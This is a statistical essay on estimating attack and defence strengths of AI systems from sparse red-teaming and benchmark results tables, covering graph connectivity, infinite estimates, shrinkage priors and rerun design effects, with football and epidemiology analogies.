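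*Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data* (Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz, 2002) proved this rule for wages, modelled as a worker's effect plus a firm's effect. Workers correspond to attackers and firms to defenders, and a line joins each worker to every firm that has employed them. The French payroll data covered 1,166,305 workers and 521,180 firms in 141,552 pieces, so the data can determine 1,545,933 quantities. Most of the pieces were tiny, but the largest contained 84% of the workers.

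Their method for finding the pieces works equally well for a results table. It starts with any attacker, adds every defender that attacker has met, then every attacker those defenders have met, and continues until nothing new turns up. The attackers and defenders found this way form one piece. If any others remain, the method starts again from one of them.

For the three systems in the fitting loop's worked example, the count is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, one less than the number of results, which is why the table could contradict the model in only one way. Two systems that face only each other give four points and two lines, so there are two pieces and the count is 4 − 2 = 2. If A succeeds in 80% of its attacks on B and B in 20% of its attacks on A, the results determine only those two rates. From them we can calculate that A's total a + d is higher than B's by 2.8 on the logit scale. As in the duel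 between Tartaglia and Fior, the difference could lie entirely in attack, entirely in defence or in any mixture, and no number of further attempts between A and B would settle which.

Peng and colleagues show that if an organiser fills cells at random in a large table with r attackers and a similar number of defenders, the share of filled cells must be at least about log r / r for the graph to be connected. That is under 1% for a thousand attackers. Small tables need a much larger share. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders, filling 15% of the 400 cells at random leaves one or two systems without any result on average, while filling 30% almost always avoids this. A planned schedule needs far fewer results, because 39 well-chosen cells are enough to connect all 40 systems.

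A connected graph can still give poor estimates if only a few lines join its parts. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* reviews results that link the precision of such estimates to a measure of how tightly the graph is connected. A schedule with only the minimum number of cells needed to determine the estimates also has no extra cells for testing the model.

### Rings and odd cycles

Counting results and parameters without drawing the graph can give the wrong answer. Suppose four systems meet in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A), and each system in a pair attacks once and defends once. The 8 results don't determine the estimates, even though the model has only 7 free parameters (a general level, three attack strengths and three defence strengths).

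The eight results are not enough to determine the estimates, because the graph has two pieces. The attack points of A and C connect only to the defence points of B and D, and the attack points of B and D connect only to the defence points of A and C. This means 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 of the results are independent, and the other two only test the model.

If every success rate in the ring is 50%, setting all strengths to zero fits the results. Giving A and C attack strengths of 1 and defence strengths of −1, and B and D the reverse, fits equally well. When A attacks B, for example, the logit is 1 − 1 = 0, and when B attacks A it is −1 − (−1) = 0. In both sets, the attack strengths sum to zero and so do the defence strengths, so the usual anchors do not rule out either set. But the sets give different predictions for pairs that never met. For A attacking C, the first gives a 50% chance of success and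 the second gives 88%.

The total a + d is zero for every system in both sets. The ring therefore determines an overall rating for each system but not the balance between attack and defence, which is what separate ratings are supposed to add.

One result for A attacking C joins the two pieces and raises the count to 7. The estimate of the missing number then depends on that cell alone. If A succeeds in 16 of 20 attacks on C, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 58% to 92%. The gap between A's and B's attack strengths could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4, no matter how many attempts the other eight cells contain.

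When every pair that meets does so in both roles, the schedule can be drawn as a graph with one point per system and a line between each pair that has met. The attack and defence strengths are then determined, apart from the anchors, if this graph is connected and contains an odd cycle, meaning a closed loop through an odd number of systems. Each step along the schedule switches roles in the attacker-defender graph, for example from A's attack to B's defence to C's attack. A loop of three systems that starts at A's attack point therefore ends at A's defence point, which links A's two roles, while a loop of four leads back to A's attack point.

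Any full round robin of three or more systems contains a triangle and so meets the condition. The schedules that fail divide the systems into two groups, with contests only between the groups. This could easily happen if two laboratories each tested only the other's systems. The results would show which of the first laboratory's systems attacks best, but not whether its attackers are stronger than the second laboratory's. One contest between two systems from the same laboratory would make that comparison possible. So would one system attacking a copy of itself, if the model also holds for such contests.

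### Estimates that run to infinity

A connected graph is necessary but not sufficient for finite estimates. An attacker that never succeeds still gets an estimate of minus infinity, and estimates can also be infinite when every system has both successes and failures. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) gives an example from educational testing. The table below restates it with attackers P to S, four targets and one attempt per cell (1 is a success).

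| Attacker | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row and every column contains both successes and failures, but P and Q always succeed against targets 1 and 2, and R and S never succeed against targets 3 and 4. If we raise the attack strengths of P and Q and the defence strengths of targets 3 and 4 by the same amount, the fit to those eight cells improves and the fit to the other eight does not change. The likelihood therefore has no maximum at finite values. The table shows that P and Q are better attackers than R and S, but we cannot estimate how much better. A single success for R or S against target 3 or 4 would be enough to determine the gap.

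In 1957, L. R. Ford found the condition under which paired comparisons determine the estimates. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states it, the estimates are finite if and only if the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. The condition also fails if the teams can be divided into two groups that never played each other, because neither group then lost a game to the other.

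Butler and Whelan extend the condition to teams with different strengths at home and away by treating "team i at home" and "team i on the road" as separate competitors. The same approach works for attack and defence, with each system treated as two competitors, one that attacks and one that defends. In the table above, P, Q, target 3 and target 4 form a group that won every contest against the other competitors.

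The condition is easier to check as a graph with arrows. An arrow runs from an attacker to a defender if the attacker has succeeded against it at least once, and from the defender to the attacker if an attack has failed at least once. The estimates are finite if every point can be reached from every other point along the arrows. Fischer (1981), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model*, proved a condition of this form for the Rasch model when some responses are missing. Bertoli Barsotti (2014), in *Identifying Guttman structures in incomplete Rasch datasets*, extended it to graded results, which is useful if judges score a jailbreak on a scale instead of as a success or failure.

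If every cell contains at least one success and one failure, all the arrows run both ways and a connected graph is enough to determine the estimates. Cells with three attempts often contain only successes or only failures, so infinite estimates are a common problem in sparse tables.

The problem is easy to miss. Linacre took ten years to notice it in a set of marks for 80 Olympic skating performances that he had analysed many times. The five best performances had only marks of 58 and 59, and no other performance had a mark above 58, so the gap between the two groups had no finite estimate. The program needed more than 700 rounds to fit the marks, compared with about 20 for most data sets.

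*On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* describes the same symptom in the fitting loop, where the strengths can grow without limit while the predicted table settles. A program that stops after a fixed number of rounds will then print large but arbitrary strengths. Analysts should check the arrows before fitting and treat very slow convergence as a warning.

Infinite estimates are less of a problem with counts than with successes out of attempts. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin, 2019) gives one condition for finite estimates that covers both. Under the Poisson model, only zeros can make an estimate infinite, because a count has no upper limit. Under the logit model, cells in which every attempt succeeded can also do so.

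Their remedy is to set aside the cells that the model would predict perfectly and fit the others, which leaves the remaining finite estimates unchanged. For an attacker with no successes, this means removing its whole row. Its failures then don't raise the estimated strengths of the defenders it faced, which is reasonable, since an attacker of strength minus infinity would fail against any defender. The analyst can still report an upper limit on the removed attacker's success rate. If it failed in all 60 attempts on one target, its true success rate there is probably below 5%.

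The usual alternative is to add a penalty or prior that keeps every estimate finite. Xu and colleagues needed one because every solver solved the same 39% of their valid problems, and the likelihood alone would put the difficulty of each such problem at minus infinity. With the penalty, the size of those difficulties depends on a weight the researchers chose. The weight therefore also affects the setters' ratings, because a setter's rating is the average difficulty of its problems, including the ones that every solver solved.

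### Systems that play only one role

The red-teaming table of Panfilov and colleagues has results for nearly every possible pair, so its graph is connected and the results determine 22 + 29 − 1 = 50 quantities. These are enough to compare all the attackers with one another and all the targets with one another. But the closed commercial models appear only as targets, so they have no total or balance of attack and defence strengths.

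The attack and defence averages also cover different sets of systems. An open model could be above average among the 22 attackers and below average among the 29 targets only because the targets include well-protected commercial models. Before concluding that it attacks better than it defends relative to the field, the analyst should take both averages over the systems that played both roles.

A system that only attacks or only defends is still useful if it has several opponents. A target that 22 attackers have tried helps to compare those attackers, even if it never attacks. An attacker that has met only one target does not help, because it adds one result and one strength parameter, which can always be set to match that result exactly. Removing it would leave the estimates for every other system unchanged.

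## How should estimates be made from very few results?

Maximum likelihood estimates strengths from the observed results alone, however few there are. An attacker that succeeds in all three of its attempts therefore gets an infinite attack strength and ranks above one that succeeds in 95 attempts out of 100. Shrinkage corrects this by pulling each estimate towards a common or predicted value, more strongly when there is less data behind it.

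*Mixed Models and Shrinkage Estimation for Balanced and Unbalanced Designs* (2021) recounts the best-known example, in which Efron and Morris predicted the batting averages of 18 major league players from their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. A player with 18 hits in 45 at-bats is probably good but probably also lucky, so the best prediction is between his own record and the group's average.

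### Adding imaginary results

For counts, shrinkage takes a simple form:

estimated multiplier = (k + successes) / (k + expected successes)

The expected successes are the number an average attacker would have scored against the same defenders with the same exposure. A multiplier of 2 means that the attacker succeeds twice as often as an average one. The constant k is the amount of imaginary evidence that the attacker is average. With k = 4, the formula adds 4 to both the actual and the expected successes.

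| Successes | Expected | Raw ratio | Multiplier, k = 0.5 | Multiplier, k = 4 | 95% interval, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.40 | 0.56 to 2.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.22 to 1.75 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 2.90 | 2.43 | 1.68 to 3.31 |

The top and bottom rows have the same raw ratio, but 30 successes are much better evidence than 3. The estimate is a weighted average of the raw ratio and 1, and the weight on 1 is k/(k + expected successes). With k = 4, that weight is 80% if 1 success was expected and 29% if 10 were.

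The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose attackers' multipliers α follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 1, whose density is proportional to α^(k−1) e^(−kα). The Poisson likelihood of y successes when E were expected is proportional to α^y e^(−Eα). Multiplying the two gives α^(k+y−1) e^(−(k+E)α), which is proportional to the density of a gamma distribution with mean (k + y)/(k + E). The standard deviation of the original distribution is 1/√k, so choosing k = 4 means assuming that attackers typically differ from the average by about 50%. A smaller k allows larger differences.

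The fitting loop needs only one change. With the scale set so that the average attack number is 1, the analyst adds k to the top and bottom of each division. In the worked example with systems A, B and C, the attack numbers on that scale are 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43. With k = 4 and the vulnerabilities kept fixed, they become 1.53, 0.90 and 0.64, so A's lead over C drops from a factor of 4 to 2.4. C's number moves most because C faced the strongest defences and had the least opportunity to score.

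Researchers in drug safety use the same formula to find side effects that patients report more often than expected. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013) used a more elaborate version on the records of about 3.4 million patients. Their method pulled every ratio of observed to expected diagnoses towards the average in their data, which was about 1.5. They doubted whether this was justified, because a ratio of 1 would mean that the drug had no effect. Pulling estimates for AI systems towards an average raises the same question, because the average depends on which systems the researchers included.

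### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

With many competitors, the data can determine k. A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes*, gives the example of 9,461 car insurance customers, of whom 7,840 made no claims in a year and one made seven. Fitting a gamma distribution to these counts gives 0.164 expected claims next year for a customer who made none, 0.398 after one claim and 0.633 after two. These figures correspond to an average of 0.21 claims and a k of about 0.7, which is small because drivers differ greatly in risk.

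For successes out of a number of attempts, the equivalent formula is

estimated success rate = (k × m + successes) / (k + attempts)

where m is the average success rate. With k = 2 and m = 50%, an attacker with three successes in three attempts gets 80% instead of 100%.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested different values of k on 79 pairings of an AI system with a benchmark. For each pairing, a program saw between 0 and 31 outcomes and predicted the rest. The score below is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and a program that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

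| k | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.209 |
| 32 | 0.229 |

Too little or too much shrinkage gave worse results, but any k between 0.5 and 8 worked about equally well. The researchers tuned their method on the same 79 pairs, so the slight advantage of k = 2 over k = 1 may be luck. The pairs also varied widely, which favours a small k. A group of similar AI models would need a larger one.

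### The full model

The formulas above treat the expected successes as known, but they depend on the defenders' strengths, which the analyst must estimate from the same table. A hierarchical model estimates everything together:

- successes of i against j: binomial, with nᵢⱼ attempts and probability pᵢⱼ
- logit(pᵢⱼ) = μ + aᵢ − dⱼ
- aᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread σ_a
- dⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread σ_d

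The spreads are standard deviations and, like k, control how strongly estimates are shrunk. A spread of 0.5 on the log scale corresponds to a k of about 4. The model estimates the spreads too, so the amount of shrinkage depends partly on the data. If the well-tested attackers all have similar strengths, σ_a is small, and the model pulls a poorly tested attacker's estimate strongly towards the average. If their strengths differ widely, it pulls the estimate much less.

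For a single strength, a good approximation is

weight on the system's own results = σ² / (σ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the estimate from those results alone. With σ = 1, an attacker with 6 attempts in even contests (s = 0.82) keeps 60% of its own estimate, and one with 100 attempts (s = 0.2) keeps 96%.

Researchers usually fit such a model by simulation. A computer redraws one parameter at a time from its probability distribution, given the data and the current values of all the others, and repeats this thousands of times. After the draws from an initial settling period are discarded, sets of strengths appear in proportion to their probability given the results. The averages of the remaining draws are the estimates, and their ranges give the intervals.

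*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide when a language model has answered enough prompts. It shrinks estimates most for prompts with few responses, which matters because stopping early on some prompts leaves them with fewer responses than others.

### A football season, and the pull on the best teams

Baio and Blangiardo (2010), in *Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results*, gave Maher's football model this structure. They drew the teams' attack strengths from one normal distribution and their defence strengths from another, and fitted the model to Italy's 1991–92 Serie A season. The estimates appear in their earlier talk, *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for the Prediction of Football Results* (2009).

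Each of the season's 18 teams played 34 matches, but the 95% interval for attack strength excluded the league average for only three teams (Milan, Napoli and Foggia), and the interval for defence strength excluded it for only six. Foggia is an example of why separate estimates of attack and defence are useful. Its attack raised its scoring by 41% compared with an average team, but its defence raised its opponents' scoring by 45%.

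The model pulled its estimates for the strongest and weakest teams too far towards the average. The talk compares the real 2005–06 table with the medians of simulated seasons.

| Team | Real points | Simulated points | Real goals, for–against | Simulated goals, for–against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juventus (1st) | 91 | 76 | 71–24 | 67–31 |
| Milan (2nd) | 88 | 79 | 85–31 | 79–35 |
| Messina (18th) | 31 | 39 | 34–58 | 37–56 |
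| Treviso (20th) | 21 | 35 | 24–56 | 29–54 |

Some narrowing is correct, because the best team in any season has usually also been lucky. But the simulation removed over a quarter of Juventus's advantage over the average team, which conceded about 50 goals. Baio and Blangiardo call the result "overshrinkage".

The problem comes from using a single bell curve for all teams. Most teams in a league are close to each other, so the estimated spread is small, and the model then treats a team far from the rest as an unlikely accident. Baio and Blangiardo addressed this with a mixture model, which fitted the data better. A mixture model uses several curves, for example one each for strong, middling and weak teams. It estimates the probability that a team belongs to each group, and pulls a strong team towards the average of strong teams instead of the league average.

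Over-shrinkage is a serious fault in AI safety testing, where the exceptional attacker is often the system that testers want to find. Unfortunately, a mixture needs many competitors, and a table of eight AI systems may contain only one or two exceptional ones, too few to estimate a group average and spread for them. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010) warn more generally, in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, that shrinkage can produce erratic and misleading estimates when the groups differ significantly. A table that mixes small, old models with the newest commercial ones fits that description, so their common average is a poor value to shrink either kind towards.

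### Letting attack inform defence

The basic hierarchical model treats a system's attack strength and defence strength as unrelated. A joint prior links them by drawing each pair (aᵢ, dᵢ) from a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ. If we measure both strengths in standard deviations from the average, a system with attack strength a has an expected defence strength of ρa, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

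With a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between attack and defence strength, a system one standard deviation above average in attack is expected to be 0.8 above average in defence, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Even with no defence results, its defence strength is between −0.4 and 2.0 with 95% probability. Without the correlation, the interval would be −2.0 to 2.0. A few defence results would narrow it further. The correlation also gives an estimated attack strength for a commercial model that researchers have used only as a target. A report should label that estimate as a prediction from other systems.

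Whether linking attack and defence strengths helps depends on how correlated they really are. *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) gives an example from the 2015–16 German Bundesliga, in which Stuttgart were in the top third for goals scored but conceded the most, while Ingolstadt scored the second fewest but had one of the four best defences. In Baio and Blangiardo's estimates for Serie A in 1991–92, the correlation between attack and defence strength is only 0.28, although noise in the estimates probably makes it look weaker than it is. At 0.28, the spread of the predicted defence strength is only 4% smaller than with no link.

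General ability should help an AI system both to set hard problems and to solve them, which would make attack and defence strengths correlated. But a system's resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on how its developers trained it to refuse, which has little to do with its skill as an attacker. The analyst can estimate the correlation, ρ, from the results, but this takes many systems. A correlation of 0.8 measured on eight systems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96, even if the strengths are known exactly.

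### Using outside scores

Researchers usually know something about a system before it plays, such as its score on a general capability benchmark. The prior for attack strength can use that score:

aᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean β × scoreᵢ and spread σ_a

The model estimates the slope β from all the attackers together and shrinks each attacker towards the value its score predicts. The spread σ_a then measures only the differences the score does not explain, so it is usually smaller and the shrinkage is stronger.

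Suppose a capable new attacker succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts on a defender that an average attacker beats half the time. Its own results give an attack strength of −1.39 with a standard error of about 0.79. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks this to −0.85, or a 30% success rate. Now suppose the attacker's capability score predicts a strength of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around that prediction. Using this as the prior moves the estimate to 0.03, or 51%, because the prior has more than twice the weight of the ten attempts. That is sensible if capability predicts attack strength that closely, but badly misleading if the new model is an exception. It also makes some later analyses circular, because part of any relationship between these estimates and capability scores will come from the prior.

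Several studies use outside information in related ways:

- **Earlier versions.** Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, centred each team's strengths on its values from the previous season. They also blended the scoring rates with rates inferred from seven bookmakers' odds. An AI model could start from its predecessor's strengths in the same way, but the prior should be loose. The largest jump between successive Gemini Flash versions at chess was about 1.0 on the logit scale.
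- **Components.** Whitaker and colleagues estimated the abilities of individual footballers and added them to the team's scoring rate. For AI, the components could be the underlying model and the attack tools that it runs with.
- **Known opponents.** Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, first estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from the results of 102 language models. They could then rate a new model from a few well-chosen questions. With ten questions per benchmark, the model's predicted rank on a second benchmark of the same skill was wrong by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for a rival method.
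- **Similar tasks.** *BayesAME* (2026) groups benchmark questions by how other models scored on them, and assumes that a new model's abilities on similar groups are highly correlated.

Outside information doesn't always help. Ergun and colleagues set a starting prediction for each system using public test results from a collection of more than 17 million responses. At k = 2, the error on their 79 pairs was 0.2003, compared with 0.1996 when starting from 50%. For more than half of the pairs, their method had no usable history for the particular system and used a global average instead. After 31 outcomes, starting predictions from 10% to 90% all led to nearly the same error (0.174 to 0.175), so a poor starting prediction matters mainly when there are few results.

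### When the prior decides the answer

The spread of strengths is hard to estimate from a handful of systems, because each one provides just one noisy example of how far systems lie from the average. The analyst must therefore also choose a prior distribution for the spread, and this choice affects every estimate in the table.

*Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2018) studies the case of only two sources of data. One estimate had a standard error of 0.8 and the other 0.2, about what 6 and 100 attempts in even contests would give. In the model, the final value for the less precise source gives its own estimate 20% of the weight if the spread is fixed at 0.25, and 76% if it is fixed at 1. Two data points are hardly enough to distinguish these spreads.

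They recommend a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 or 1 for effects on the log-odds scale, which puts 95% of the probability on spreads below about 1 or 2 respectively. When Röver and Friede moved the two estimates apart, the model estimated a larger spread and borrowed less information. The final interval then barely changed however far apart the estimates were, which gives some protection against pulling a truly exceptional system towards an ordinary one.

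Egidi and colleagues used a much looser prior, a half-Cauchy distribution with a scale of 2.5. It puts half its probability on spreads above 2.5, at which a team one standard deviation above average would score at least 12 times as many goals as an average team. This hardly matters with nine seasons of data, because the results determine the spread well, but with four AI systems such a prior would barely shrink the estimates.

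The analyst should fit the model several times, for instance with half-normal prior scales of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and report which conclusions change. If X is the strongest attacker under all four scales, its top ranking doesn't depend on which one is used. If X leads only under the loosest, 2, it may have had few attempts and good luck.

When the schedule leaves a contrast undetermined, its estimate depends only on the prior. In the earlier two-system example, where A succeeds in 80% of attempts and B in 20%, even unlimited attempts cannot show how much of A's lead of 2.8 comes from attack and how much from defence. A hierarchical model still gives a split, but the split comes from its prior.

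| Prior | A's lead in attack, with 95% interval | A's lead in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Both spreads 1, no correlation | 1.4 (−0.6 to 3.3) | 1.4 |
| Both spreads 1, correlation 0.8 | 1.4 (0.5 to 2.3) | 1.4 |
| Attack spread 1, defence spread 0.5, no correlation | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.5) | 0.6 |

The likelihood is identical in all three rows. With the correlated prior, the interval excludes zero, and an unwary analyst would report that A is clearly the better attacker. The software gives no warning, because all the estimates are finite and the fit converges normally. A Bayesian analysis therefore still needs the counting rule for the attacker-defender graph. If the rule shows that the results do not determine a contrast, the analyst should state that the estimate comes from the prior.

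### Penalised likelihood

Penalised likelihood, which Xu and colleagues used for *MathDuels*, is a simpler method that gives similar estimates. The computer maximises

log-likelihood − Σ aᵢ² / (2σ_a²) − Σ dⱼ² / (2σ_d²)

The extra terms penalise large strengths. Maximising the penalised likelihood gives the most probable set of strengths under normal priors with the same spreads, so choosing a penalty is equivalent to choosing a prior.

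If an attacker fails in all five attempts on a defender that an average attacker beats half the time, the penalised estimate of its strength depends strongly on the spread.

| Spread σ_a | Estimated attack strength | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 38% |
| 1 | −1.18 | 24% |
| 2 | −2.13 | 11% |
| No penalty | minus infinity | 0% |

Evidence from genetics suggests that penalised estimates are more reproducible than maximum likelihood estimates. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* uses count data to estimate how much each gene's activity differs between two strains. The study split its samples into two halves and estimated the differences separately in each. The penalised estimates agreed much better between the halves than the maximum likelihood estimates did, because the penalty had shrunk large but poorly supported differences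 towards zero. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since estimating zero for every gene would give perfect agreement, so an analyst should also check how well the estimates predict held-out results.

The main drawback of penalised likelihood is that it can't be used to estimate the spread along with the strengths. If the analyst adds the full normal density to the formula and maximises over σ_a as well, the estimated spread shrinks to zero, which makes every attacker identical. The analyst must therefore fix the spread in advance or choose it by predicting held-out results, as in the comparison of k values above. A sparse table leaves few results to hold out, so several spreads will often predict them about equally well. A hierarchical model averages over all plausible spreads, and its intervals include the uncertainty about them. Penalised likelihood is a reasonable choice for quick ratings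 of many systems, and the hierarchical model is worth the extra computation when the table is small and the intervals matter.

### Reporting intervals and ranks

A table of strengths without intervals invites readers to trust every difference in it. The simulated draws from a hierarchical model make it easy to calculate an interval for any quantity of interest:

1. Take one draw, which contains a strength for every attacker and every defender.
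2. Calculate the quantity from that draw, such as X's lead over Y, X's success rate against Z, or X's rank among the attackers.
3. Repeat for several thousand draws.
4. Report the middle 95% of the values.

Comparing two systems requires an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) uses joint draws, which account for any dependence between the two estimates, to calculate the probability that one method beats another.

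Ranks are usually much less certain than they look. Milan had the highest attack estimate in Serie A in 1991–92, but treating the published estimates as independent and normally distributed gives a probability of about 80% that its attack was truly the best. Sampdoria had the eighth-highest of the 18 estimates, but its rank could plausibly be anywhere from about 4th to 16th. AI systems often have fewer recorded attempts than a football team has scoring chances in a season, so their rank intervals can easily cover most of the table.

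Because each system has two strengths, there is also no single natural way to rank the systems. Ley and colleagues suggest either publishing separate rankings for attack and defence, or simulating a round-robin tournament from the estimated strengths and ranking the teams by the results. For AI systems, the simulated tournament corrects for uneven schedules, but the ranking it produces depends on how many attacking and defending turns each system gets.

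Which end of an interval matters depends on the decision. Brown and colleagues list a drug-diagnosis pair for investigation only when the lower end of the interval for its ratio exceeds a threshold, which prevents false alarms. With a threshold of 1.5, only the attacker with 30 successes in the first table of this section would be listed. Somebody deciding whether a model is safe to release should look at the upper end. The attacker with no successes has an estimated multiplier of 0.8, but its interval reaches 1.75, so it could still be considerably stronger than average.

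## What changes when the opponent is a fixed benchmark task?

The models so far treat the attempts in a cell as repeated matches between the same pair, each a fresh draw from the distribution of results that the pair would produce. When Arsenal visit Manchester United again, the teams play a new game, so the score adds information about both sides. Many AI results come instead from benchmarks, which are fixed lists of tasks that every system attempts. Running a benchmark task again gives the system another try at the same problem. The result helps to measure how random the system's answers are, but adds no information about how it would do on other tasks.

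*Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an older theory of testing that defines a pupil's true score as the average over endless independent sittings of the same test, with the pupil forgetting the questions each time. Nobody can run that experiment on a pupil, but it is easy with a frozen AI model because every session can start without any memory of the last. The true score still applies only to that particular test, though. A company that wants to know how well a system patches software cares about flaws that are not in the benchmark, so it has to treat the tasks as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does this by treating the questions as drawn at random from a much larger population.

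### What reruns are worth

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the system attempts each one R times. If we use its average score to estimate its success rate over the whole population of tasks, the variance of that estimate is

variance = (B + W/R) / N

B is the variance of the system's success probability across tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures the randomness of a single attempt. Rerunning each task more times shrinks W/R towards zero but doesn't change B, while adding tasks reduces the error from both.

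The within-task correlation is ρ = B/(B + W). It is 0 if the system is equally likely to pass every task, and 1 if it always passes or always fails each one. Treating all N × R outcomes as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 50 tasks run 5 times each with a within-task correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 250/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 73.5, so the 250 outcomes give about as much information as 74 independent ones.

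| Design, with ρ = 0.6 | Outcomes | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 250 | 74 | 5.8 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs each | 1,000 | 81 | 5.6 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 83 | 5.5 points |
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | 250 | 250 | 3.2 points |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic and may be low. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The within-task correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, so even unlimited reruns would have narrowed a model's confidence interval by 23% at most. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half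 as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking could not be told apart.

The same pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for a different question, how the model would score on a rerun of those 99 problems. An analyst therefore has to decide what to estimate before calculating an interval.

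Reruns help more when many tasks are of middling difficulty. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the within-task correlation is one third. Two runs per task then reduce the variance by a third, and unlimited runs reduce it by two thirds. Reruns might also help more at a higher sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) than at the fairly low one Zhou and colleagues used. In Miller's example, lowering the temperature to zero would make every task a certain pass or a certain failure, so B would triple and the variance would be as large as with a single run at the normal temperature.

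The false precision from counting reruns as separate matches also makes a hierarchical model shrink its strength estimates too little towards the group mean. Suppose attackers' strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale. With 250 independent attempts in even contests, an attacker's own results should get 94% of the weight in its estimate. With an effective sample of 74, they should get only 82%.

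Results on different tasks can also be correlated. Benchmark builders often generate attack prompts from a few templates, and prompts from the same template tend to give similar results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, which produces a design effect of 3.4, the same as in the 50-task example above. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage.

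### A benchmark has only one side

A benchmark task fills a column in a results table as a defender would, but it never attacks. A benchmark of exploit-writing tasks therefore measures only one ability per system, as in the Rasch model, and leaves defence unmeasured. Adding a benchmark of patching tasks measures defence, but in a second one-sided table. The systems' attack points in the attacker-defender graph connect only to the exploit-writing tasks, and their defence points connect only to the patching tasks. The graph therefore has two separate pieces, and the zero of each piece's scale can be set independently.

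Suppose a system scores 70% on writing exploits and 40% on patching. The logits are 0.85 and −0.41, a gap of 1.25. The system may be better at attack, or the patching tasks may be harder. If the organisers replaced the patching tasks with ones 1.25 logits easier, the system would score 70% on both.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had a similar problem when they compared a hate-speech scale fitted to human ratings with one fitted to the ratings of nine language models. They linked the scales by assuming that one survey question was equally difficult on both. Linking an exploit benchmark to a patching benchmark would need a similar assumption, and it's hard to think of a task that could serve as the shared question.

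Building the attack and defence tasks around the same flaw helps only partly. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three systems on 209 known software flaws. An exploit passed if it visibly triggered the flaw, and a repair passed if the patch applied, the program still built and the exploit no longer worked.

| System | Successful exploits | Successful repairs |
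|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Pairing ensures that the two sets of tasks contain the same flaws, but it does not make their pass marks equally demanding, so we can't conclude from the first row that GPT-5.5 is better at attack than at defence. Comparisons between systems are safer. On the logit scale, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.0 in exploits but only 0.1 in repairs, and making every repair task harder by the same amount would not change either lead.

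Whether repair or attack scores are higher also depends on the software. In five other environments, whose flaws were not public, Heldt and colleagues found that repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three. The difference ranged from +0.17 to −0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the agents where to look in the source code raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the environments and made no difference in the other two.

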